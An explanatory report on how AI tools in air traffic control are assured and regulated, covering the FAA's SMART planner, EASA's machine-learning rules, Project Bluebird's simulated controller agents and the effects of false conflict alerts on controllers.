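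An embedded safety officer is useful but works inside the project, so cannot provide an independent assessment. Users' requests are a good reason to collect data on more routes, but they are little evidence of whether the first routes went well. It is also unclear whether the FAA considers SMART to have been in operational use or on trial since September. If it is in operational use, the validation should have come first. If it is still on trial, the FAA expanded the trial nationwide before the first stage had finished.

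Larsen found the assurances insufficient. If SMART left controllers' procedures unchanged, he said, aviation labor groups would be saying so, but "we are hearing the opposite". But in its public statement, the union said only that it had no basis for judging.

### Does an advisory tool need less assurance?

The best argument for the FAA's approach is that SMART only advises. A participant in the project told Ogozalek and Pawlyk in May that it was not aimed at "safety critical functions". Managers can refuse its suggestions and controllers still separate the aircraft, so it needs less proof than software that instructs pilots.

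How much evidence SMART needs depends on how a bad plan can affect traffic. Suppose a sector can handle 19 aircraft and SMART forecasts 17, so it suggests no changes, but 23 arrive. The controller then has four aircraft too many, with less time to watch each pair and less room to turn them.

A suggestion can also create an overload by moving too many flights into a neighboring sector, and late route changes give staff extra work. The FAA says SMART should open up capacity (ExecutiveGov). If managers respond over time by letting sectors run closer to their limits, each forecasting error will leave less margin.

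A rough calculation shows why the size of these errors matters. The figures are invented. Suppose SMART misses an overload in 1 busy sector-hour out of 100, staff fail to catch 1 in 10 of those misses, and 1 in 1,000 of the overloads that get through ends with two aircraft closer than the separation minimum. The chance of all three is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million busy sector-hours.

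Suppose storms raise all three at once, to 1 in 10, 1 in 2 and 1 in 100. The product is then 0.0005, or one in 2,000, which is 500 times higher. The layers protect best when they fail for separate reasons, but a bad storm weakens all of them together. Nobody can estimate the first probability for SMART without its error rates, so an assessment that only notes the later human checks would be incomplete. The FAA's manual similarly warns that a risk acceptable in one part of the airspace system can create unintended risk in another unless staff analyze the parts together.

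SMART's advisory label also has to remain accurate. Duffy had already made it less clear in April with his remark about notices to controllers (DroneXL (2026)). At the launch, Bedford said "we are now making those subtle trajectory changes", FedScoop reported. He may have meant only reroutes that local managers approve. But if facilities start passing SMART's suggestions to controllers as changes for aircraft already in flight, an assessment of SMART as a planning tool would no longer cover how the FAA uses it.

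### Can a forecast hallucinate?

The lawmakers who requested the audit feared that SMART could "hallucinate safety-critical information" (MeriTalk). The term "hallucinate" comes from chatbots, which can make up a rule or a conversation. A model that forecasts how many aircraft will be in a sector can't do this because it doesn't write sentences. Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI" (CNA), apparently to make this distinction.

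The forecast can still be wrong even when the model assigns it high confidence. The model may count a canceled flight that is still in the schedule data, or treat a missing weather reading as clear sky. Conditions may also differ from those in its training data. For instance, a program that averages many decision trees can never forecast a higher count than the highest in its training records. If the busiest hour on record had 24 aircraft, it will not forecast 30, even if the flight plans clearly point to 30. The FAA has not said whether SMART uses this method, but every type of learned model has some similar limit.

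SMART could produce something closer to a real hallucination if part of it handles language. MeriTalk lists air traffic control communications among SMART's data streams, but the FAA has not explained what that stream contains. If it contains voice recordings that software transcribes, the software may occasionally insert words that nobody spoke, and a forecast could then include a runway closure that never happened. If a language model wrote an explanation beside each suggestion, that explanation could also sound sensible without matching the calculation.

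"Hallucinate" is mostly the wrong word, but calling the system "dumb AI" doesn't address the concern behind it. A traffic manager who knows that a model is predictive knows what kind of mistakes to expect but not how many, and an incorrect prediction of 17 looks the same on the screen as a correct one.

### What 180 reroutes can show

The FAA's published results for the 180 reroutes concern delays and fuel. Suppose that none of the 180 caused any harm. That is less reassuring than it sounds. If each reroute has a probability p of causing harm, independently of the others, the chance that n reroutes in a row cause none is

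(1 − p)ⁿ

At the usual 95% confidence, the highest harm rate still compatible with a clean record is the rate that gives a 5% chance of seeing no harm in n reroutes. That rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 180 reroutes, it is 3/180, or about 1.7%. If one reroute in 60 caused harm, the FAA would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no harm in 180.

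Nobody thinks the true rate of harmful reroutes is close to 1.7%, but 180 flights are too few to rule it out. If SMART rerouted 1% of the FAA's 44,000 daily flights, that rate would mean about seven harmful reroutes a day. The table shows how many clean reroutes would support stronger claims, and how long SMART would take to reach those numbers at its early rate of 3.6 a day.

| Reroutes without harm | Harm rate is probably below | Time at 3.6 a day |
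|---|---|---|
| 180 | 1.7% | 50 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.3 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 23 years |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million | 2,300 years |

National use should raise the daily number of reroutes, perhaps by a lot. Still, demonstrating the very low accident rates that aviation expects by counting accident-free reroutes will take too long to be useful.

The 1.7% bound is also optimistic. It assumes that the reroutes are independent, but flights on the same day share the same weather and forecast. If the danger depends mostly on the day, the sample is closer to 50 days than to 180 flights, and the bound rises to 3/50, or 6%. The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice any harm, including a sector overloaded by a rerouted flight. It leaves out every overload that SMART failed to predict, because those produced no reroute to count.

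SMART's forecasts are a much better source of evidence. If it forecasts a sector's traffic every 15 minutes, it makes 96 forecasts a day for that sector and 4,800 in 50 days. Neighboring forecasts overlap, so they amount to fewer than 4,800 separate tests, but still far more than 180. The FAA could compare each forecast with the radar record, separately for calm and stormy days. False alarms would be hard to count, as they are for the conflict probe, but missed overloads would be easier because there was no warning for anyone to act on.

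## The European rules for AI in air traffic equipment

In Europe, a regulator outside the organization using a tool like SMART could ask the questions that members of Congress have put to the FAA. Each country has an air traffic control provider and an authority that supervises it, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts the common rules and certifies some of the equipment. The provider and its supervisor are not always fully separate. In France, both are branches of the same civil aviation directorate, much as in the FAA, but EASA is outside that directorate.

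If a European center wants to replace its conventional conflict probe with a program trained to predict separation conflicts 20 minutes ahead, the program's manufacturer needs approval for the equipment, and the center has to show that the switch is safe.

### Approving the equipment

Regulation 2023/1768 divides ground equipment into three groups by use. EASA must certify equipment that controllers use to talk to pilots, separate aircraft or prevent collisions. For equipment such as radars and navigation beacons, an approved design organization declares that its product complies. For the rest, which includes flow management software, the provider or an approved design organization issues a statement of compliance.

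The learned probe would almost certainly need a certificate, because controllers would use it to find conflicts. A planner like SMART would need only a statement if it only balanced demand. Under these rules, a manufacturer could not describe its tool as loosely as US officials have described SMART, because who has to approve the tool depends on the description.

EASA's *NPA 2025-10* (2025) proposes changes to the technical specifications for all three groups. According to EASA, the plan for its AI rules also lists Regulation 2023/1768 among the laws to adapt, along with the rules for service providers and controllers' licenses.

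### Approving the change

A certificate covers the equipment but not how a particular center uses it. Under Regulation 2017/373, an air traffic control provider has to assess the safety of any change to its equipment, procedures or the work of its staff. It identifies hazards, evaluates the risks, checks that the change meets its safety criteria, and decides how to monitor it in use. These steps are similar to the FAA's five, but the European test is more explicit. The system has to be as safe after the change as before, unless the provider can justify a temporary reduction in safety by a later improvement or a permanent one by other benefits. The provider can measure safety against a numerical level of risk, a recognized standard or the performance of the existing system.

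The provider must notify its national authority of the change. The authority then decides whether to review the safety assessment, based on how severe the consequences could be and whether the argument is complex or unfamiliar to that provider. If the authority reviews it, the provider must wait for approval. A center's first learned conflict probe would probably meet both conditions. A new forecast of sector counts might not, and the provider could then start using it without a review.

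An organization that manages only traffic flow has the narrower duty of showing that its service behaves as specified. The centers that receive the traffic assess how that service affects aircraft. A center's assessment would cover, for example, the hazard of a planner failing to forecast an overloaded sector.

### Levels of AI

EASA has also published a series of non-binding concept papers on machine learning, which show applicants what evidence they can expect EASA to request. The papers classify systems by how the software and its user share the work. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes four levels, and the concept papers subdivide the upper three.

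| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information without a direct user or any link to decisions |
| 1A | Helps a person gather or analyze information |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action |
| 2A | Carries out decisions and actions that a person directs |
| 2B | Decides and acts while a person supervises and can step in |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts a person only when necessary |
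| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision |

These levels do not rank systems by danger. A level 1 probe that controllers trust completely could do more harm than a level 2 program that assigns radio frequencies. EASA therefore wants the amount of evidence to depend on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the system. It also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal operations. That question would be hard to answer for SMART, because its users can refuse a suggestion but cannot redo the forecast behind it.

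### The operational design domain

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the learned part of a system to work. For the probe, it might cover cruising flights above 24,500 feet, a list of aircraft types, winds up to 150 knots and a minimum rate of radar reports. Software can use these written limits to check for some kinds of distribution shift. If the wind reaches 170 knots, the probe can display a warning, and the controller can fall back on the radar picture.

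Every condition can be within its limits while the combination is missing from the model's training data. If designers divide ten conditions into five bands each, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. An archive of a million flights would leave about nine in ten of them empty, even if no two flights shared a combination. Many of the empty ones are impossible or unimportant, but someone has to decide which. EASA gives developers only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operations into evidence about the machine-learning component, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

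### Learning assurance

Engineers normally assure software by linking each piece of code to a requirement and testing until they have run every part of the program. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that this fails for neural networks because nobody can link a network's internal numbers to particular requirements. A single test also runs practically the whole network, so engineers could reach 100% coverage with it and learn almost nothing.

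EASA's approach is learning assurance, a planned process that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning. Developers still specify and test the whole system in the usual way, and add a second cycle covering the data, training and trained model.

The data have to represent the operational design domain. Developers must check that the data are accurate and correctly labelled, look for gaps and biases, and keep separate sets for training and testing. Conflict prediction has the same problem as retraining SMART, because controllers prevented nearly all the conflicts in the archived traffic. The developer has to reconstruct what would have happened without the controllers' instructions, which introduces errors.

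EASA prefers to examine the finished model, fixed in one version, and to rely as little as possible on the training tools. Developers must be able to trace that version back to its data and show that moving it to the operational computers did not degrade it. If they later change those computers, they must work out which evidence to produce again. Retraining creates a new version, so developers who retrain a tool every month would need a quick way to repeat much of the work.

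Generalization means performing well on flights outside the training data. EASA asks for a bound on how much worse the model could be in use than in testing. One simple bound, which has a probability δ of being wrong, is

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of independent test cases. Suppose the probe gets 200 of 10,000 cases wrong, an error rate of 2%. With δ = 0.05, the added term is √(3.00 / 20,000), or 1.2%, so the true rate is probably below 3.2%. This formula is loose because it holds whatever the true rate is. A calculation designed for counting errors gives just over 2.2%. To shrink the added term to 0.1% with the simple formula, the developers would need about 1.5 million cases.

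Both results assume that test cases are independent and come from the same conditions as future flights. Encounters from the same few days would therefore provide less evidence, as with SMART's 180 reroutes. EASA has funded a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), on how to assess generalization, data coverage and robustness in practice. EASA's *First public deliverable for Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) research project* describes the project's 260-page report.

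The second issue of the concept paper, from 2024, focuses on models that learn from labeled examples before use and do not change afterwards. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA also won't at first accept learned parts at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft equipment. Assurance levels set how rigorously developers must work, based on how much harm a failure could do. Being a small piece of a larger system does not lower a learned part's assurance level.

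### Explanations and human factors

EASA distinguishes explanations for developers and auditors, who need to find out why a model made an error, from explanations for users, who need to decide what to do. A controller with eight minutes to resolve a conflict needs to know which two aircraft are involved, where they will pass, and how certain the forecast is, not which inputs most influenced the network. EASA wants explanations to be understandable, reliable and on time, and expects extra safety measures where nobody can fully explain a model's output. The system also has to record enough data for monitoring and accident investigation.

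The human factors guidance covers training, alerts, how people override the software, and what they do when it fails. For the learned probe, the center would have to test controllers with realistic false alerts and missed conflicts, because a trial in which the probe was always right would show little about how they handle its errors.

### From guidance to rules

EASA published its first formal proposal on AI trustworthiness on November 10, 2025. It sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers AI at levels 1 and 2, assistance and human-AI teaming (AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025)). Comments closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet responded to them or published a second proposal, which will apply the standards to individual fields such as air traffic management (AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the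 Cockpit*). Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* dates this phase of the work from 2024 to 2027.

The guidance has moved ahead of the rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper that adds level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and logic). Comments closed on August 12.

The EU's AI Act affects air traffic equipment through aviation law. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that lawmakers must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when they write aviation rules for AI used as a safety component. These requirements cover matters such as data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, and do not apply directly to manufacturers of air traffic tools. EASA says its 2025 proposal responds to this amendment.

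The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Most of its provisions were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, and its classification of AI in regulated products as high-risk from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the second date to August 2028. EASA's timetable matters more to the maker of a conflict probe, because the Act's requirements will not affect the probe until they appear in aviation rules.

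### The industry standard

EASA's proposal also refers to a draft standard, ED-324, known in the United States as ARP6983. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it. They want regulators to accept it as a way of showing compliance, so that applicants do not have to negotiate each method separately.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the August 2025 draft of the standard. The draft covers aircraft and air traffic equipment, but only models that learn from labeled examples and stay fixed in use. Developers can't use the standard if the safety analysis puts the learned part above a middle assurance level (C on the scale for aircraft software). It also leaves out human factors and information security, which separate subgroups are studying. A tool could therefore meet the standard without anyone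 checking whether controllers can use it safely.

The committee has struggled to finish the standard. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the August draft had a target date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a later target, the third quarter of 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the committee lists the standard as a draft due on December 31, 2026.

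### Three tools under these rules

The table applies the rules to three tools: a planner like SMART, the learned 20-minute probe, and a resolver that chooses how to separate two aircraft and sends the instruction itself. EASA has not classified these tools, so the entries are interpretations of its guidance.

| | Planner | Conflict probe | Automatic resolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI level | 1B | 1A, or 1B if it suggests solutions | 2B if a controller supervises, 3A if a controller only responds to alerts |
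| Equipment approval | Statement of compliance | EASA certificate | EASA certificate |
| Main hazard | An overload that nobody expects | A conflict with no alert | An instruction that causes a conflict |
| Key measurements | Missed overloads and false alarms, by horizon and weather | Missed conflicts and false alerts, by warning time and closest distance | Losses of separation across many simulated encounters |
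| Key human test | Can a traffic manager spot a bad suggestion during a storm? | Do controllers still find conflicts the probe misses? | Can a controller take over in time? |

The planner's developers would also have to test what it does when data streams fail, and whether accepting many of its suggestions could overload another sector. Its forecasts would be easy to score, except where managers had acted on them.

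The probe's developers should report results for climbs and descents separately from cruise, where prediction is easier. EASA tried its guidance on a related program that predicts climb and descent rates, and its concept paper includes the case (EASA). But predicting climb rates well is only part of what a conflict probe must do, and a predictor's average error is a poor guide to how it performs on the rare pairs of aircraft heading for a conflict.

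The resolver needs much more evidence. Its developers would have to simulate pilots who respond late or refuse an instruction, and aircraft that lose radio contact. They could count losses of separation across huge numbers of simulated encounters, as the designers of ACAS X counted near-collisions. But a wrong instruction could put two aircraft on a collision course, so the safety analysis might well place the learned part above the ED-324 limit. Developers could get around this by letting the learned part propose solutions and having a conventional program reject any that break the separation minimum. Most of the safety evidence would then have to cover the conventional program, which could check only the trajectories it had, and those would still contain errors.

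### Cost, numbers and black boxes

Critics can object that the process is slow, since EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and still has no final AI rules for air traffic equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues contrast this standards-first approach with the FAA's approach to aircraft equipment, in which the FAA learns from individual projects. Collins Aerospace, which employs one of the paper's three authors, proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It chose a function with low safety consequences, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would be enough to approve it. The FAA could thus settle questions about data and testing on an actual project before it had a general standard.

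EASA can also apply the concept papers to a single application through special conditions. Maastricht has used a learned route predictor since 2018, so the lack of final rules has not kept machine learning out of European air traffic management. The wait probably causes more difficulty for tools that help with separation, because each applicant has to negotiate its own evidence without knowing whether the final standard will accept it. Small suppliers are likely to find this hardest. EASA acknowledges that some AI tools bring demonstrable safety benefits, which delay can postpone. For learned conflict predictors, though, most of the evidence of a benefit comes from recorded traffic.

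Another fair complaint is that there is no agreed numerical target for learned components. Airliner designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but certifiers have no such figure for judging whether a 2% error rate is acceptable. Conventional software has no such figure either, because its assurance levels set how carefully developers must work, not how often the program may fail. The draft ED-324 leaves developers to derive performance requirements from the needs of the whole system.

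Under Regulation 2017/373, a practical starting point for assessing the learned probe is the performance of the system it replaces. Rozen calculated that URET missed 0.4 to 0.6% of direct collision courses five minutes ahead. To show with 95% confidence that a learned probe misses fewer than 0.5%, the developers would have to test it on about 600 independent collision courses without a miss, or more if it missed any. They could create these by shifting recorded flights in time so that their paths meet. They would also have to run the old probe on the same traffic, because Rozen's figures come mostly from good days.

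Lack of explainability is the hardest objection to answer, because even the engineers who trained a neural network largely cannot explain how it reaches its results. When a conventional probe gives a false alert, an engineer can often trace it to an outdated route or a wrong climb profile, but a network's error may have no such cause. Engineers can produce heatmaps of the inputs that influenced a result, but these can look convincing without explaining the error.

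Measured reliability can make up for some of this. A controller can learn that one in five of a probe's alerts is valid without knowing how the probe works. Developers can also choose designs that are easier to inspect. In the climb predictor by Pepper and colleagues, for example, an engineer can check whether the learned thrust and drag are plausible.

Neither approach settles who is responsible when the output is a probability. Researchers at Innaxis and their partners, who took advice from EASA in studying how to certify AI assistants for aviation, expected such predictions to require new liability models. If a probe shows a 26% chance of conflict, a controller may sensibly wait for a better forecast, but an investigator will review that decision knowing the outcome.

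## Project Bluebird: testing AI agents in a simulated British airspace

Project Bluebird is developing software that predicts and resolves separation conflicts. Its AI agents watch the traffic in a sector and choose instructions for the aircraft, as a controller does. The project is a partnership between NATS (the UK's main air traffic control provider), the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI) and the University of Exeter.

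The project began in July 2021 as a five-year program with a £3 million public grant, according to CANSO's *Propelling the application of artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (2021). The University of Exeter's *Multi-million project will shape the future of sustainable aviation* values the whole collaboration at £13.75 million. The original goal was for AI to control a section of real airspace in live trials, working with controllers (sUAS News, *Project Bluebird*, 2021). NATS's *Project Bluebird* describes the more modest aim of finding out how agents could help controllers handle growing traffic.

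### A copy of London's upper airspace

The agents work in a digital twin of the London Area Control Centre's airspace above 19,500 feet. Pepper and colleagues built it from records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. The records include radar positions about every six seconds, flight plans, weather and controllers' instructions, which most learned predictors in other research lack.

Researchers choose which of the 32 sectors to simulate. Elsewhere, aircraft follow their recorded tracks. When an aircraft enters a simulated sector, the software takes over its movement, and the aircraft responds to the agent's instructions. A simple pilot program carries out each instruction after a realistic delay, and researchers can make it simulate a misunderstood instruction.

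The twin's learned model varies each aircraft's climb, descent and speed, so the same instruction can produce different paths. Without this variation, agents that learn by practice could memorize exact paths that no real aircraft repeats. The model can also give a single most likely prediction, which Pepper and colleagues compared with a week of real Boeing 737-800 descents from July 2019. Its average error in descent rate was 566 feet a minute, against 1,009 for the standard BADA performance figures. If an error of 566 feet a minute lasted two minutes, the predicted altitude would be wrong by more than the 1,000-foot separation minimum. Both predictions also used winds that meteorologists reconstructed afterwards, while a live system would have only forecasts.

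### Choosing an instruction

An agent has to predict how an instruction would affect every aircraft nearby and get each flight to the altitude agreed with the next sector. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) estimate that a controller has between 100 and 200 possible instructions for each aircraft. That makes at least 10,000 combinations of instructions for two aircraft. The project has developed five agents, and the table covers four.

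| Agent | How it chooses | Published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | Follows a decision tree of rules drawn from interviews with experts | Trainee exam; observation by controllers |
| Falcon | Repeatedly varies the planned paths of several aircraft and keeps the better versions | Trainee exam; observation by controllers |
| Reinforcement-learning agent | Uses a neural network trained by trial and reward | Two aircraft in an artificial sector |
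| Mallard | Tries standard solutions and simulates each one first | Simplified scenarios; review by controllers |

Hawk and Falcon, which have had the most realistic tests, were not built with machine learning. Their results show how well the project can test an agent, but are little evidence of whether a machine-learning agent would pass.

### Controllers watch the agents

In the newest tests, controllers commented aloud as they watched Hawk and Falcon manage a simulated sector (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, November 2026). For a chosen flight, the screen marked the other aircraft that limited what the agent could safely do. Falcon's screen also showed its planned paths. The researchers report the controllers' comments but no scores, and do not say how many controllers took part.

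The markings helped controllers find faults. Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk because it was catching up with another flying 12 knots slower, a difference one controller called "basically nothing". At that rate, it would take 25 minutes to gain 5 miles. Hawk also kept another flight on assigned headings when controllers thought it could have gone back to navigating for itself. Controllers found Falcon harder to follow because it showed plans for so many aircraft at once.

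Controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling, and they trusted an agent less when it repeated a mistake. The sessions are evidence that people can diagnose an agent's behavior when they have time to study it, but a controller responsible for a busy sector would have less time.

*Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026) addresses the related problem of identifying which aircraft affect one another. After controllers commented on an early version, the researchers added the range of altitudes each aircraft could plausibly reach.

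### The trainee examination

NATS trainees take a five-month basic course before advanced training. They practice on about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, then take an exam with exercises they have not seen. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project adapted this exam for AI agents, with help from instructors and working controllers.

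Each agent controlled traffic in three half-hour exercises. An instructor watched each exercise, graded the agent's skills on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and gave written reasons. A certified assessor then considered all the reports and judged each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate needs a satisfactory grade in every skill to pass. The table shows which skills the assessor found satisfactory.

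| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In January, Hawk failed three times to get an aircraft to its agreed exit altitude. The developers changed its rules to fix this and to detect conflicts earlier, and in August every aircraft reached its exit altitude. Pepper and colleagues describe this version as close to a passing grade, which is generous because safety was the skill it still lacked.

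Neither agent let two aircraft come closer than the separation minimum. They failed on safety because NATS expects trainees to ensure separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instructions follow. For example, if a flight is climbing toward traffic that will cross its path at 35,000 feet, the software may predict that the two will pass 10 miles apart. A controller can ensure separation by clearing the climb only to 34,000 feet until they have passed, so that they stay apart even if the radio fails or the flight climbs faster than expected. The assessor found six cases in which Hawk did not ensure separation, and one unsafe instruction.

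Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three exam exercises. If Hawk took the same three in August, its developers had already received detailed comments on how it performed in them, so the second result is weaker evidence of how it would handle new traffic.

To check whether instructors agree with one another, the researchers also had at least seven of them independently score each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Agreement was well above chance but far from complete, at 0.64 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Instructors agreed about as much when they scored agents as when they scored trainees.

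### Learning by trial and reward, and planning by simulation

The reinforcement-learning agent had a much simpler task than the exam. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues placed two aircraft at the same altitude in an artificial sector and let the agent turn them but not change their altitude or speed. Training rewarded the agent for keeping the aircraft near their routes and well apart, and penalized frequent instructions. Training took about 60 hours on a modern server.

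The researchers compared two versions of the agent. The first could turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and separate software merged repeated turns into a single instruction. The second could choose turns of up to 90 degrees directly, which gave it 37 options instead of five. In 100 half-hour runs, the aircraft lost separation once with the first version and nine times with the second.

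Even one loss of separation in 100 runs is far too many for real traffic, particularly with only two aircraft in the sector. The better version also gave an average of 81 instructions per run, or one every 22 seconds. That is about 40 per aircraft, and the researchers' criterion for success was fewer than 30.

Mallard's design comes closer to what the examiners mean by ensuring separation. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mallard plans an efficient path for every aircraft and simulates up to an hour ahead. If two aircraft conflict, it tries a standard solution, such as moving both to parallel lanes, and simulates the whole sector again. If that creates a new conflict, it tries to resolve that one too, or goes back and tries a different solution. It is meant to accept only plans that also work with different winds,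 slow pilot responses and 15 minutes without radio contact.

Mallard's approach depends on airspace with fixed, GPS-guided lanes, which leave far fewer choices than free turns. So far, the evidence consists of walkthroughs with controllers and early tests in simplified scenarios. Mallard checks its plans in the same digital twin that researchers use to test it. If the twin makes a type of aircraft descend too fast, a plan that relies on the fast descent will pass both tests. A convincing evaluation would need recorded flights or a separate simulator.

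### What a pass would show

Passing the basic exam does not qualify a person to control real aircraft. After advanced training, controllers must still qualify on each sector they work (Procter and Rouncefield, *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, 2026). An agent that passed the exam would have reached an early stage of a controller's training.

The exam also relies on abilities that examiners can reasonably expect of a person. A trainee who handles three exercises well will probably handle a slightly different fourth one sensibly, and will know to ask for help if the radar picture makes no sense. Software can handle the same three and then fail because of a small change that no trainee would notice. If three exercises pass without a loss of separation, the true rate of losses in similar exercises could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Examiners can accept such a small sample from a trainee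 because they also know how people learn and have watched the trainee for months.

The adapted exam leaves out two of the six skills that NATS grades. One is communication, because the agents send typed commands through the simulator instead of using a radio. They can send several commands at once, while a controller shares one frequency with every pilot in the sector and has to notice when a pilot repeats an instruction incorrectly. The other is human factors, which includes recovering after a mistake. The exam also fixes the agreements with neighboring sectors in advance, so agents never have to negotiate them.

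Researchers can test an AI agent thousands of times, which is impractical with a human candidate. The twin runs a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so 10,000 half-hour exercises would take around 100 hours. Instructors cannot watch that many. The twin counts losses of separation automatically, but that count can miss the agents' main fault, which was failing to ensure separation. Carvell and colleagues are still developing numerical measures that match the instructors' judgment.

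### From the simulator to live traffic

For the exam, the researchers checked the digital twin against the simulator at NATS's training college. They replayed trainees' instructions in the twin and compared the resulting paths. Average errors were 0.17 to 0.26 miles sideways and 10 to 37 feet vertically. Instructors had suggested tolerances of 2.5 miles and 500 feet, and in the worst of the three exercises about 8% of aircraft exceeded them. The researchers checked these aircraft by hand for any effect on the planned conflicts.

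This is good evidence that the project copied the exam accurately, but it compares one simulator with another. The exam also used an aircraft model tuned to match the college's simulator instead of the probabilistic one, so Hawk and Falcon did not have to handle the realistic variety of climbs and descents that was a main reason for building the twin.

Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, set out what evidence would show that the twin matches real traffic. They divide the argument into the source data, the twin's replay of those data, its predictions and the agents that use them. Each part depends on the one before it, so an error in the radar records can affect every later part. They do not yet claim that the twin has met this standard, and their argument covers accuracy, not the safety of using an agent.

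The twin does not yet cover all of a controller's routine work. It does not support holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly at or above a certain speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. Researchers have to set up emergencies such as radio failures by hand, although an agent's mistakes could matter most in these cases.

A shadow trial would give an agent live data and record its choices without sending them to pilots. Aerospace America reported plans for a 2026 experiment that would feed an agent real-time information. In January, Keane and colleagues wrote that the project had recently gained access to live data but was still developing the twin's ability to use them. By early December 2026, the partners had published no results from a shadow trial or from a live trial in which an agent controlled real aircraft. Procter and Rouncefield wrote in November that it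 was still not specified how agents would be used in air traffic control, if at all. An agent might control a sector under supervision or only recommend instructions. Supervising an agent could erode controllers' skills, and UK controllers must already work at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified on a sector.

The twin itself is already in practical use, because NATS has adapted it for recruiting controllers.

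A shadow trial would test whether an agent copes with late or missing data and whether it finds the same conflicts as the controller. It would be a weaker test of how well the agent resolves them, because if the agent chooses to turn an aircraft that the controller leaves alone, live traffic would not show what the turn would have led to. The twin could simulate that, but aircraft in neighboring sectors would keep following their real tracks, and the controllers there would not react to the turn.

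## Conflict alerts and the people who receive them

SMART and the conflict probe rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes, as would an AI agent that controlled a sector under supervision. The safety this adds depends on whether people notice the mistakes in time. The best evidence comes from controllers, who have worked with automatic conflict alerts for decades. Frequent false alerts could lead them to ignore real ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Accurate software could instead lead them to stop looking for conflicts themselves, a form of automation bias, which is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, without enough checking.

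### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a conflict probe checks 1,000 pairs of aircraft, 10 of which are on course to come too close. It detects 95% of real conflicts and raises false alerts on 5% of harmless pairs.

real alerts = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alerts = 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

The controller gets about 59 alerts, of which 9.5, or 16%, are real. The software classifies 95% of the pairs correctly, but most alerts are false because harmless pairs outnumber conflicts 99 to 1. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

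| Case | Alerts per 1,000 pairs | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| The example | 59 | 16% |
| The probe detects every conflict | 60 | 17% |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 1% | 19 | 49% |
| Only 1 pair in 1,000 is a real conflict | 51 | 2% |
| 100 pairs in 1,000 are real conflicts | 140 | 68% |

Detecting more of the real conflicts barely changes the share of alerts that are correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate raises that share a lot, but unless the forecasts improve, engineers can lower the rate only by alerting later or missing more conflicts. They usually prefer false alarms to missed dangers, as *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains, so they set alarms to go off on weak evidence of danger.

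In an extreme case in upper airspace over West Africa, 313 of the 315 short-range conflict alerts that controllers received in 11 months were false, according to *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms (2024)*.

In the example, the other 941 pairs raise no alert, and on average only about one in 1,900 such pairs is a real conflict. The absence of an alert is therefore far more reliable than an alert. A controller who keeps checking these pairs will almost never find a conflict, which makes it tempting to stop.

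### What controllers do with false alerts

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for the cry-wolf effect in real traffic. They used radar tracks around 495 conflict alerts at US en route centers to determine whether each alert was true and how the controller responded. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with a range of 28% to 58%. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, reports 497 alerts at five facilities, 47% of them false.

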